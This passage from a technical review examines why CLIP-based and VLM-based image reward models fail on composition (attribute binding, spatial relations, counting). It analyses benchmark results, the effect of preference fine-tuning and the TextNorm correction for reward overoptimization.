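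They wrote 18,100 prompts of increasing complexity, with one or two kinds of creature and up to two attributes, verbs or relations. They paired the nouns at random, which gave prompts like "a crab lifting a rhino" that nobody could guess from experience. They then trained a decoder, based on the language model T5, to reconstruct the original text from its vector. The training data was about three million web captions that included none of the test prompts, and the text encoder stayed fixed. A prompt counted as recovered only if the decoder got every word right.

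The table gives results for two sizes of CLIP and for SentenceBERT, a text-only encoder trained to place similar sentences close together.

| Type of prompt | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 38.2% | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6% | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8% | 23.6% | 32.8% |
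| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2% | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| two cats | 0.3% | 3.0% | 37.3% |
| two cats and four dogs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| a cat that is not orange | 18.0% | 10.4% | 32.8% |

Some of these failures are harmless. The decoder turned "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which counts as an error but keeps the number. It also tended to embellish short prompts, for example by adding a hand to a prompt about a tarantula. Word-order errors are more telling in prompts where each attribute has to go with a particular object. For the larger CLIP model, even when the decoder got all the words in these prompts right, it put them in the wrong order 55.5% of the time.

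Vector size doesn't explain the loss. When Kamath and colleagues trained a T5 encoder specifically to make its vectors decodable, the decoder recovered 92.9% of the prompts, excluding those with numbers and negations. The average for the larger CLIP model was 28.5%. The T5 vector had 1,024 entries, compared with 512 and 768 for the two CLIP models.

Some errors can come from the decoder itself, for example when it describes the more likely of two scenes, so the researchers also tested whether poor recovery is associated with poor matching. They collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ by one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". Each caption describes only one of the two photographs, as in Winoground.

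The text and image scores also come from Winoground, and chance is 25% for each. When the decoder got at least one of the two captions wrong, the larger CLIP model passed the text score on 17% of the pairs and the image score on 4%. When the decoder got both right, the figures were 53% and 41%. Part of this gap must arise because some types of caption, such as those with "left" and "right", are hard in both tests. But CLIP shows no sign of matching captions well when the decoder can't recover them.

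Even when a text vector contains enough information for the decoder to recover the prompt, the model may not match the prompt to the right image. One version of CLIP has a text encoder that started from RoBERTa, a language model. The decoder recovered 92.3% of prompts like "a cat on the left" from this model's vectors, but the model had a text score of only 10% and an image score of 1% on the corresponding photographs.

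### Information that doesn't reach the score

A model like PickScore might give two prompts almost the same score because their text vectors are nearly identical. It might also do so when the vectors clearly differ, but in a direction unrelated to the one in which the image encoder records the fact that distinguishes the prompts.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) supports this explanation. The study used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. CLIP preferred the true caption to one with the colours swapped in only 56% of the CLEVR scenes, which contain simple shapes, and in 50% to 51% of scenes in two sets with animals. The researchers then trained a linear classifier for each kind of object to identify its colour from eight options, first using CLIP's image vectors and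 then its text vectors. On new CLEVR scenes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time with image vectors and 100% with text vectors.

A control experiment makes the text result less impressive. The researchers trained encoders to register which colours were present without linking them to objects, and classifiers on those vectors still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. With a pure bag of words, a classifier could only guess between the two colours, so the control encoders probably kept some word order by accident. The fair baseline for the text vectors' 100% is therefore the control's 85%, not the 12% expected from random choice. The gap is wider for images, where the original vectors reached 96% and the control 66%.

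Another experiment supports the image result. The pictures contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contained one red sphere. A list of the colours and shapes present would be the same with or without the red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vector detected it with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, but comparing the image with captions did no better than chance.

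If both vectors hold the information in different directions, a fixed rotation or stretching of one of them might be enough to bring them together. Koishigarina and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and learned one matrix A from captions with swapped attributes:

r(x, c) = E_image(x) · A · E_text(c).

Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR pairs and from 50% to 94% on one of the animal sets. The gains were smaller with photographs, where a matrix trained on COCO captions raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Some of the improvement with photographs may have little to do with the images. CLIP's image vectors have much in common, so a matrix can also learn to lower the score of captions that sound wrong, whatever the picture. The CLEVR result is better evidence of alignment because neither caption sounds worse than the other.

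The classifier found every colour in the text vector, while the decoder recovered under a quarter of the prompts about an orange cat and a brown dog. The decoder had a harder task. It had to write a whole sentence about unfamiliar combinations after training on ordinary web captions, whereas the classifier chose among eight colours for a familiar object and trained on captions of the same form. The decoder could therefore fail even if the information was in the vector, but the classifier's success doesn't show that the information would survive in a long, realistic prompt. In crowded CLEVR scenes, accuracy from the image vector fell from about 90% to about 60%. The study covers only which attribute belongs to which object, not negation or position.

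The image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use T5 alongside CLIP to encode prompts. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these generators' remaining errors in binding and position also come from misaligned information, but its experiments used much smaller generators.

### Left, right, on and under

The evidence on spatial relations is less encouraging. Ordinary photographs nearly always show a mug on a table and a dog under one. For *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) therefore took their own photographs of every position they wanted to test, including a mug under a table and a dog on top of one. Their test, What'sUp, has 205 sets of four photographs. In half of the sets, an object is on, under, left of or right of a piece of furniture. In the others, it is in front of, behind, left of or right of another object on a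 tabletop. A model has to choose the right caption from four that differ only in the preposition. A companion test, COCO-spatial, offers two captions for each of 2,687 ordinary photographs.

| Model | What'sUp (chance 25%) | COCO-spatial (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 47.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.1% | 49.5% |
| CoCa | 29.4% | 46.7% |
| BLIP-2, contrastive score | 29.0% | 53.7% |
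| BLIP-2, matching score | 37.6% | 53.0% |
| XVLM, larger version | 41.9% | 65.0% |
| BLIP, further trained on question answering | 47.8% | 62.0% |
| Humans (estimate) | 100% | 97.3% |

Some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every picture. The larger CLIP model did no better than the smaller one.

Kamath and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image vectors represent position by adding and subtracting them. For example, they took the vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the one for a mug under the table, and added the one for a bowl under the table. If "on" and "under" have a consistent direction, the result should be closest to the vector for a bowl on the table. This worked in 9% of cases, compared with 61% for colours. With four positions to choose from, 9% is below chance, probably because the result stays close to the bowl vector that was added. The problem with position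 may therefore start in the image encoder, before any text is involved.

One likely reason is that web captions seldom mention position. In LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion images with their captions, words such as "under" and "left of" appear in about 0.2% of captions. Many of those captions teach a model little about position, because "left" can mean the viewer's left or the subject's, and "above" adds little to a caption about a house and water when houses are rarely anywhere else. The batch argument also applies here. A batch of 32,000 captions contains several dogs, so training rewards a model for distinguishing a Bernese mountain dog from other breeds. But a batch almost never contains the same dog both on and under the same table, so training rarely rewards the model for distinguishing those positions.

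A small experiment with "behind" fits this explanation. The word "background" occurs in 0.84% of LAION-2B captions, more than all the prepositions in the study combined. Two CLIP models trained on LAION data averaged 52% accuracy on captions that placed one object "behind" another, where chance is 50%. They averaged 67% when the captions placed the same object "in the background" instead. The researchers found no other common word they could use in this way.

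More examples did not solve the problem, though. Training CLIP further on four million LAION captions with prepositions raised its What'sUp score from 31.0% to 33.1%. When the researchers added captions with the opposite preposition, CLIP couldn't fit the training data. They infer that it had narrowed the choice to two captions but couldn't distinguish between them. An even split between two captions would give a loss of 0.69 on the usual scale, but the loss stayed at about 5, so something else probably went wrong too. Training on spatial captions from COCO and a similar collection raised accuracy by 14.6 points on tests from the same sources but lowered it by 4.3 points on What'sUp, apparently because CLIP had learned where things usually are in those photographs.

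### Counting to ten

Rarity in the training data is a more plausible explanation for errors with number. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss et al., 2023) searched a LAION collection of 400 million images for captions with a spelled-out number that matched an automatic detector's object count. It found over 158,000 images for "two" and about 100 for "ten". For more than six objects, people mostly write "many" or "a group of", and numbers in captions often refer to ages, times or addresses.

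CountBench contains 540 of these images, with 60 checked images for each number from two to ten. The model compares each image with nine versions of its caption, one for each number, so random choice would be right 11% of the time. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 31.7% and was off by 1.5 on average. A replication, *CountCLIP* (2024), got 27.5% for the untrained model. No whole number of correct answers out of 540 gives 27.5%, so the replication probably used a slightly different set.

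Paiss and colleagues' training experiments help to separate the effect of the data from that of the training task.

| Further training of CLIP ViT-B/32 | CountBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| General web images and captions | 32.9% |
| The same, plus images with a verified count | 44.3% |
| The same, plus a wrong-number caption for each counted image | 75.9% |
| Wrong-number captions, but without verifying the counts | 49.8% |

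Adding more captions with correct numbers improved results by 11 points. Training the model to choose between "three dogs" and "six dogs" for the same picture added another 32. The rarity of captions with correct numbers is therefore part of the cause, but ordinary contrastive training also makes poor use of the good captions it has, because the word "dogs" is usually enough to identify the picture. The result may overstate how well the method works for large numbers, since many of the web images with high counts show simple rows or grids of objects.

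### What joint processing changes

In a VLM such as LLaVA-1.5, the language model processes parts of the image together with the words of the prompt. It can therefore relate the word "black" to the region that contains the mug, without first compressing the whole prompt into one vector.

Such models also differ in their training task, which is mainly to predict the next word of a text. Suppose the picture shows a black mug with red liquid and the caption so far reads "a black". A model that has extracted only a list of the colours and things in the picture has to split its prediction evenly between "mug" and "liquid", which gives a loss of 0.69 on that word. A model that has linked the colour to the mug has almost no loss. Any caption with two attributes can therefore train the model to make such links, even without a similar caption in the same batch. The training signal is weaker when the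 next word is easy to guess from the text alone, as in "the horse is eating the".

The What'sUp results only partly support the idea that joint processing helps. BLIP-2's matching score, which combines image and text before the final comparison, beat its contrastive score by nearly nine points on What'sUp but not on COCO-spatial. XVLM did better on both, but its training data also linked each phrase to the region of the picture it described, and Kamath and colleagues think this finer supervision explains its lead. CoCa was trained to write captions as well as to match images with text contrastively, and it did no better than CLIP. But the test probably used its contrastive score, which would leave out anything it learned from writing captions.

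A VLM can also fail to use information that its image encoder provides. LLaVA-1.5 uses the image encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear classifiers could detect an odd object like the red sphere from a CLIP image vector, but LLaVA-1.5 did poorly at finding such objects in a 2024 study they cite.

Later VLMs do much better. GPT-4.1 achieved a group score of 69.75% on Winoground, up from 14.5% for the best model of 2022. This is still well below the human score of 85.5%, and the sampling error of about 2.3 points is too small to explain the gap. However, many of the sets test more than composition, and the model may have seen some of them in training. GPT-4.1 is from 2025, so its score is more likely to understate than overstate what the best VLMs of late 2026 can do.

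A reward model built on a recent VLM therefore starts from a far better base than PickScore did, but it may lose that advantage. HPSv3 replaces next-word prediction with a regression head and then trains on pairs of images that share a prompt. This training doesn't teach sensitivity to word order any more directly than CLIP's random batches did.

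## What contrasting prompts show about reward models

Su and colleagues used shared-image pairs to test eight existing scorers, from CLIP to recent models that write out their reasoning, and the VLMs that newer reward models start from. They then trained their own reward models to find out how preference data affects a VLM's compositional ability.

### Five benchmarks as shared-image pairs

The pairs come from five benchmarks. Winoground and SugarCrepe already supply a true and a false caption for each image. What'sUp has four captions per photograph and CountBench has nine, so each pair uses the right caption and one of the wrong ones. Su and colleagues' version of What'sUp also covers absolute position, such as "in the top left". The CVBench pairs come from its multiple-choice questions about spatial relations and counting in images, with the right answer as the true prompt and a wrong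 option as the false one.

The measure is pairwise accuracy, so chance is 50% on every test. Scores therefore look much higher than on the original versions, which have more captions to choose from. CLIP scored 26% to 31% on What'sUp in 2023 and 49% here, but it was guessing or nearly guessing both times.

For comparison, the table also includes accuracy on human preferences from ImageRewardDB, the dataset used to train ImageReward, where both images in a pair share a prompt. The untuned VLMs have no reward head, so their score is the probability that they answer "Yes" to "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt. All figures are percentages.

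| Model | ImageRewardDB | Winoground | SugarCrepe, swaps | What'sUp | CVBench, counting | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 82.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
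| VQAScore | 56.8 | 72.9 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 74.9 | 59.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 56.6 | 83.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-2B, untuned | 55.3 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 60.4 | 82.8 |
| SmolVLM2, untuned | 55.7 | 69.7 | 83.3 | 76.4 | 62.6 | 69.7 |

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 are the four reward models that best predict human preferences, but three of them are close to chance on Winoground and at chance on What'sUp. The untuned VLMs do better on the probes but are worse at predicting preferences. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, leads on nearly every probe but agrees with the human choice in only 56.6% of the preference pairs, slightly less often than CLIP.

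UnifiedReward-Think, a later version of UnifiedReward and the only model tested that writes out its reasoning, averaged 69.6% on the probes, compared with 77.2% for UnifiedReward. But it was trained only to choose between two images, and Su and colleagues had to prompt it to rate a single image, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

### Large differences within one model

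ImageReward picks the true prompt in 83.9% of SugarCrepe's swaps and 96.1% of its cases with added details, but only 52.0% of the What'sUp pairs. Whether it appears to judge composition well or to ignore the prompt's meaning therefore depends on which benchmark is used.

The scores may differ because the two tests cover different abilities. SugarCrepe's swaps exchange objects and attributes, while What'sUp tests position, which image-text models find especially hard. The wording of the prompts probably matters too. ImageReward starts from BLIP, which assigned a higher probability to the true caption in 77.1% of SugarCrepe's swaps even when random noise replaced the pictures. Wording alone can't identify the true caption in Winoground or the photographed sets in What'sUp, because a caption that is false of one picture is true of another. ImageReward scores 56.8% and 52.0% on them, respectively.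 Winoground covers objects, attributes and relations, so the low score there supports the view that wording matters, although Winoground is also hard for reasons unrelated to composition. Scoring SugarCrepe's prompts on unrelated pictures would show how much of the 83.9% depends on the image.

CLIP's scores also differ between the two counting tests, at 82.6% on CountBench and 57.8% on CVBench's counting questions. CountBench's images and captions come from a LAION collection, and the large public CLIP model behind PickScore and HPSv2 was also trained on LAION data, so these models may have been trained on some of the true captions with their pictures. Many CountBench images also show objects in neat rows. The CVBench figure is probably the better estimate of how well these models count in ordinary scenes.

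Su and colleagues summarise each model by averaging eight results: one each for Winoground, What'sUp and CountBench, two for CVBench and three for SugarCrepe. SugarCrepe therefore makes up three-eighths of the average. CLIP averages 68.2%, but it scores above 80% on three tests and below 60% on four others, so the average is a poor guide to its performance on any of those seven.

### The loss after preference fine-tuning

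HPSv3 is the only one of the four best preference predictors built on a VLM, and it is far better than the other three at spatial relations. But it scores 66.9% on Winoground, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues take to be its base model, scores 83.4%. They conclude that preference fine-tuning made HPSv3 lose much of what the VLM could do.

HPSv3 is poor evidence for this, because Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B as its base. If they are right, some of the 16.5-point gap on Winoground comes from progress between Qwen generations. Measuring how much would require testing untuned Qwen2-VL-7B.

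The controlled experiments don't have this problem. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-2B, a smaller VLM, for three epochs on about 120,000 preference pairs from ImageRewardDB. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained the last nine layers of the language model, about a third of its parameters. A new linear head, with random starting weights, turned the network's vector for the last token, h(x, c), into a score:

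r(x, c) = w · h(x, c) + constant.

They repeated the experiment with SmolVLM2, a VLM of similar size that uses a different language model and processes images differently. The average on the probes fell from 85.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-2B and from 76.1% to 69.4% for SmolVLM2. The next table gives the change on each test in percentage points, with the HPSv3 comparison for reference.

| Test | Qwen3-2B | SmolVLM2 | HPSv3 minus Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
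|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (ImageRewardDB) | +11.0 | +2.7 | +10.2 |
| Winoground | −9.1 | −6.9 | −16.6 |
| SugarCrepe, additions | −4.5 | −3.7 | −18.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | −6.1 | +1.3 | −17.1 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | −9.0 | −11.9 | −23.5 |
| CVBench, relations | −8.4 | −13.5 | −10.2 |
| What'sUp | −18.0 | −16.6 | −11.0 |
| CVBench, counting | −1.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| CountBench | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

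The loss is too large to be sampling error. Qwen3-2B's drop of 9.1 points on Winoground's 800 comparisons is about four standard errors. In both small models, accuracy falls most on position and hardly changes on counting, though neither VLM counted very well in CVBench's scenes beforehand. For CVBench's relations, Su and colleagues report a fall of 19.0 points for Qwen3-2B in their text, but their table shows 87.3% before and 78.9% after. Only the table's figures are consistent with the reported average of 78.4%.

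After preference training, SmolVLM2's score on the probes fell by 6.7 points, while its preference accuracy rose by only 2.7 points to 58.4%, barely above untuned CLIP. Preference training therefore doesn't always improve preference accuracy enough to justify the loss on the probes.

### Three attempts to prevent the loss

If large changes to the network cause the forgetting, smaller changes should cause less of it. Su and colleagues tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and adds a correction BA to it, where B and A are narrow matrices. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. They tested ranks of 8 and 2, and also tried fully training only the last four layers. They ran each version with three random data orders and saved eight checkpoints per run.

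All three versions kept slightly more compositional ability than the model with nine trained layers, but predicted preferences less well. None came close to the untuned VLM. The early checkpoints did worse on the probes than the later ones.

The second attempt averaged the weights of the original VLM and the tuned one:

merged weights = (1 − λ) · original weights + λ · tuned weights.

Averaging weights this way has worked for other models, and the merged model often keeps much of what both could do. Here, preference accuracy at intermediate λ was above a straight line between the accuracies at the two ends, but it was still highest at λ = 1, the tuned model. On the probes, the merged models fell below the straight line and did especially badly at small λ, where the weights are close to the original ones.

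In their third attempt, Su and colleagues dropped the new head and trained the probability of "Yes" directly, using the same Bradley-Terry formula to make it higher for the preferred image. The model's probe scores initially stayed near those of the untuned VLM and declined only mildly during training. Its final preference accuracy was about two points below that of the model with a head.

The formula may account for some of those two points. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the model cannot predict a preference with more than sigmoid(1) = 73% confidence, even if every annotator agrees. Training also changes probabilities near 0 or 1 very little. Using the log-odds of "Yes" instead of the probability would remove both limits and might fit the preferences better without a new head.

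### Forgetting, or a different way of reading the score

The tuned reward model differs from the untuned VLM in two ways. Training changed the last nine layers, and the score comes from a new head instead of the word "Yes". A head that uses the network's vector badly would lower the probe scores even if the network had kept all the abilities that Su and colleagues describe as "catastrophically forgotten".

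Several of their results fit this second explanation better. Early checkpoints were worse than late ones, as one would expect if a head with random initial weights was still learning, whereas forgetting should build up over time. The merged models were at their worst near the end of the range where the weights are nine-tenths original, and such weights can hardly have forgotten more than fully tuned ones. Su and colleagues took the head for every merged model from the tuned model, so at small λ it was applied to vectors from a network it no longer matched. Little was lost in the "Yes" version, where the readout stayed the same. That version may also have changed less overall because its training signal was weaker, but LoRA restricts change too, and it preserved much less.

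The training loss points to a specific fault in the new head. Preference data compares two images for one prompt, so each training step moves w along the difference

h(x_w, c) − h(x_l, c).

Any part of w at right angles to all such differences keeps its random starting value, apart from slight shrinkage if the training penalises large weights. This part doesn't affect preference accuracy, but it can still raise or lower one prompt's score relative to another's, so the data doesn't control b(c). The random part has the most influence early in training, when the useful part of w is small. Changes in the nine trained layers complicate this account because they can also shift b(c), and preference data doesn't constrain that shift either.

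For example, suppose the tuned model's matching part favours the true prompt by 0.2 on both images of a Winoground set. If b(c) favours one of the two wordings by 0.3, the model scores that wording higher for both images and gets only one of them right. Its pairwise accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but the interaction D is still 0.4 because b(c) cancels out of it. The model would be as good as before at best-of-n selection, because all the images share one prompt.

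HPSv3's results look like an example of this. It scores 85.9% on What'sUp, where the prompts differ by a word or two, but 79.9% on SugarCrepe's additions, where it only has to detect that a mentioned object is missing. CLIP scores 89.9% on the additions. A model that can tell "left of" from "right of" can probably still recognise objects. The false prompt is always the longer one in that part of SugarCrepe, so a tendency to score longer prompts higher would explain the result.

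There is also evidence that the choice of readout matters when the model is frozen and so cannot forget anything. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) kept Qwen3-VL models frozen and trained only a linear head, using web captions and copies with one fact changed, such as a red fence turned blue. In a comparison of heads that read different layers, the last layer was never the best. The best layer beat it by 3 to 7 points, and in the largest models the best layer was twelve below the top. The last layers of a language model specialise in predicting the next word, which may make other information harder to extract.

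Li and colleagues also compared the head with the same 32-billion-parameter VLM used as a judge that states its verdict in words. On the human-preference benchmark introduced in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), the judge agreed with people 64.6% of the time and the head 59.9%, although both used identical weights. This gap doesn't directly measure what Su and colleagues' head lost. The judge saw both candidates at once while the head scored each alone, and most of Li and colleagues' tests concern written answers about images, not prompts for image generators. Su and colleagues also trained the layers just below their head, so those layers could adapt to it.

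A change of readout can't be the whole explanation, though. Preference training gave PickScore and HPSv2 no new head, and both score with the same scaled dot product as CLIP. Yet PickScore averages 63.8% on the probes and HPSv2 66.3%, compared with CLIP's 68.2%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, they score 7.0 and 4.9 points lower than CLIP. This CLIP is probably the version they started from, because its 57.1% on ImageRewardDB matches the figure Ma and colleagues report for that version. These losses are smaller than those of the VLMs, but CLIP was already near chance on half of the tests, so accuracy had less room to fall.

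The most likely reading is that preference training damages some of the VLM's abilities and leaves others intact but poorly expressed in the score. Su and colleagues' experiments don't measure the two shares. Three inexpensive tests would help:

1. Before merging weights, Su and colleagues trained a head for one epoch on the untouched VLM. They give no probe score for that model, which can't have forgotten anything. If it scored about 78%, the readout would explain nearly all of the loss.
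2. The tuned network can still answer the "Yes" question. A score near the original 85% would mean that the abilities survived.
3. Calculating how often D is positive on Winoground, before and after tuning, would remove shifts in b(c) from the comparison.

Anyone choosing a reward model today gets the lower score whatever its cause, but anyone building one needs to know the cause to fix it. Forgetting calls for gentler training, while a bad readout calls for another layer, another kind of head, or data that constrains b(c). Su and colleagues added shared-image pairs to the preference data, which brought Qwen3-2B's average back to 85.3% with the same kind of head, so that kind of head can express the distinctions.

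### Typical images against correct ones

Shared-image pairs can't show whether a reward model would choose the right picture over a wrong one that looks better. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests this with shared-prompt pairs, each made up of a correct but unusual image and a typical image that contains a mistake. One prompt describes an animal near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks in the background. The correct image might show a penguin and two stalks, and the wrong one a robin and three. Both birds are animals, so only the number of stalks should determine which image scores higher.

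The ProtoBias benchmark covers animals, objects and people. For objects, the unusual image might show a bean bag in place of a chair. For people, it shows someone whose nationality, religion or sexual orientation goes against a stereotype about the trait in the prompt, such as wealth or education. A language model wrote the prompts from templates, and the image generator FLUX.1-schnell made 31,375 image pairs. A vision-language model then rated how well each image matched the description used to make it, and about 62% of the material passed. Roy and colleagues tested the scorers on 1,000 pairs and counted a failure whenever the wrong image scored at least as high as the correct one.

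| Scorer | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 70.2% |
| VQAScore | over 45% |
| GPT-4o | over 45% |
| GPT-5 | 24.1% |

CLIPScore and PickScore fail much more often than random scores, which would fail half the time, so they must respond to something that favours the wrong image. When CLIPScore scored the wrong animal picture higher, the margin averaged 0.25, compared with 0.19 when it scored the right one higher. PickScore is a popular reward for image generators, and best-of-n selection with it would often return the robin with the wrong number of stalks.

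GPT-5's failure rate counts ties as failures, so it overstates how often GPT-5 preferred the wrong image. In its failures on animals and objects, the wrong image's average lead was 0.000, which means GPT-5 gave both images the same rating. In the pairs with people, it sometimes did prefer the wrong image.

Typical images aren't necessarily attractive, and the results don't show which part of the score causes the bias toward them. A robin may score higher than a penguin for any prompt, which would put the bias in a(x), or it may match the word "animal" more closely, which would put the bias in m(x, c). The second explanation seems more likely for CLIPScore, since CLIP was never trained on which pictures people like. Adding a second prompt that asks for three stalks would turn each pair into a Winoground-style set, and a tester could then check whether the scorer distinguishes the number of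 stalks at all.

The labels deserve some caution too. Five annotators with a background in machine learning rated 300 image-text pairs, and Roy and colleagues report that people preferred the correct image in every case. However, the annotators gave the "correct" images of people an average score of only 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of those images evidently matched the prompt only partly, perhaps because a picture can't easily show that someone is uneducated or immoral. The correct animal images averaged 0.89, so the animal results are more trustworthy.

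### Agreement with human ratings, by category

The usual way to validate a scorer is to compare its scores with human ratings of generated images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) did this for 12 scorers on 2,400 images in eight compositional categories. The prompts, images and ratings came from an existing benchmark, T2I-CompBench++. The table gives rank correlations for some of the scorers, where 1 means the same order as the human ratings and 0 means no relation. DA Score uses a VLM to answer separate questions about each object and its attributes, and HPS is the predecessor of HPSv2. The aesthetic score does not take the prompt into account.

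| Scorer | Colour | Position in the picture plane | Position in depth | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| PickScore | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| HPS | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| ImageReward | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| VQAScore | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| DA Score | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

None of the 12 scorers is best in every category. ImageReward is best on shape and texture, VQAScore on position in the picture plane and on complex prompts, and DA Score on colour. Kasaei and colleagues conclude that question-based scorers aren't uniformly better than those that compare vectors or learn from preferences. If the images are spread evenly over the categories, each correlation is calculated from 300 images and has a standard error of about 0.05, so many of the smaller differences may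 be due to chance.

These results seem to contradict the probes. ImageReward correlates with human ratings at about 0.4 on both kinds of position, and almost matches the best scorer on number. Yet it scored at chance on What'sUp and 55.6% on CVBench's counting questions.

Both findings can be true because generated images fail in many ways. Suppose there are four images for the prompt "a cube on a sphere". The first is correct, the second has the sphere on top, the third has no cube and the fourth has neither shape. People would rate them in roughly that order. A bag-of-words scorer can't tell the first two apart, but it ranks both above the third and puts the fourth last, so it correlates strongly with the human ratings without using the word "on". The images in this study came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and from methods of the same period, which often leave objects out. A shared-image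 pair keeps the objects constant, so recognising them doesn't help the scorer.

Current generators leave out fewer objects than older ones did, so the remaining errors should be harder for such a scorer to detect. A correlation measured on images from older generators may therefore overstate how useful the scorer is now.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Multimodal RewardBench 2 uses newer generators, including GPT-image-1 and Imagen 4, but it doesn't pair one image with two prompts. Each of its 4,000 items has one task prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, so a text-to-image item has one prompt and two images. The reasoning part comes closest, because two answers may respond to the same question about the same image, but these are answers to judge, not prompts for generating an image.

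Hu and colleagues deliberately kept difficult pairs. They had nine VLM judges compare each pair in both orders, and dropped pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators rated the rest. Hu and colleagues also dropped pairs without a clear human preference, which left 1,000 pairs per task. On the remaining text-to-image pairs, individual annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time.

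| Scorer or judge | Agreement with people, text-to-image |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as a judge | 50.4% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |

ImageReward's score of 54.0% is consistent with it having relied on obvious failures in older images. But selecting hard pairs lowers every judge's score, so the drop from its 65.1% on ImageRewardDB has at least two causes. The judges also agreed with people more often, by up to 12 points, when the two images came from different generators. Images from one generator share a style, so some of the judges' success on these mixed pairs may come from recognising the style people prefer.

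The most surprising result is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right prompt in 83.4% of Winoground comparisons, the best score in Su and colleagues' tests, but chose between two generated images no better than chance. It was one of the nine judges whose agreement removed the easy pairs, which put it at a disadvantage. The way it gave its answer probably matters too. VQAScore, which uses the probability of "Yes" as its score, reached 58.3% with a model from the same family, close to the 59.1% that the ten times larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B achieved as a judge. Even so, 58.3% is far below 83.4%. Choosing between two images for one prompt also requires predicting which one people will like, which a probe with a fixed image deliberately leaves out.

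## Using contrasting prompts to correct a reward

Contrasting prompts can also correct a reward. If an image's reward is how much higher it scores with the requested prompt than with other prompts, the image part a(x) cancels, as it does in a probe. The reward model itself doesn't change. Kim and colleagues built TextNorm on this idea to reduce reward overoptimization.

### How TextNorm works

To score an image x for the requested prompt c₀, TextNorm takes m contrasting prompts, c₁ to c_m, which a rule or a language model has written. The reward model scores the image under all m + 1 prompts. TextNorm then divides each score by a temperature τ, applies the exponential function, and uses the requested prompt's share of the total as the new reward:

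share(x, c₀) = e^(r(x, c₀)/τ) / (e^(r(x, c₀)/τ) + e^(r(x, c₁)/τ) + … + e^(r(x, c_m)/τ)).

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives

share(x, c₀) = 1 / (1 + sum over j of e^((r(x, c_j) − r(x, c₀))/τ)).

Only differences between scores on one image remain, so a(x) has no effect on the share.

If the model gives every prompt the same score, each of the m terms in the sum is 1 and the share is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.20 with four alternatives and about 0.05 with twenty. A model that can't distinguish the prompts will give shares near this level to every image, good or bad. Kim and colleagues therefore read the share as the model's confidence in its score. The share isn't the probability that the image is correct, because its size depends on τ.

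The temperature τ also determines which alternatives affect the ranking. When τ is large, TextNorm ranks images by how far the requested prompt's score exceeds the average score of the alternatives. When τ is small, it compares the requested prompt with only the highest-scoring alternative.

Unlike a raw score such as ImageReward's, a share can't exceed 1, and this limit may itself help against overoptimization. With four alternatives, a lead of 5τ over each of them gives a share of 0.97, so a generator gains almost nothing by increasing the lead further.

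### The deer and the orange

The table applies the formula to the two sample images that Kim and colleagues scored for "a deer and an orange". It uses ImageReward's scores and τ = 1, a value chosen here for simplicity.

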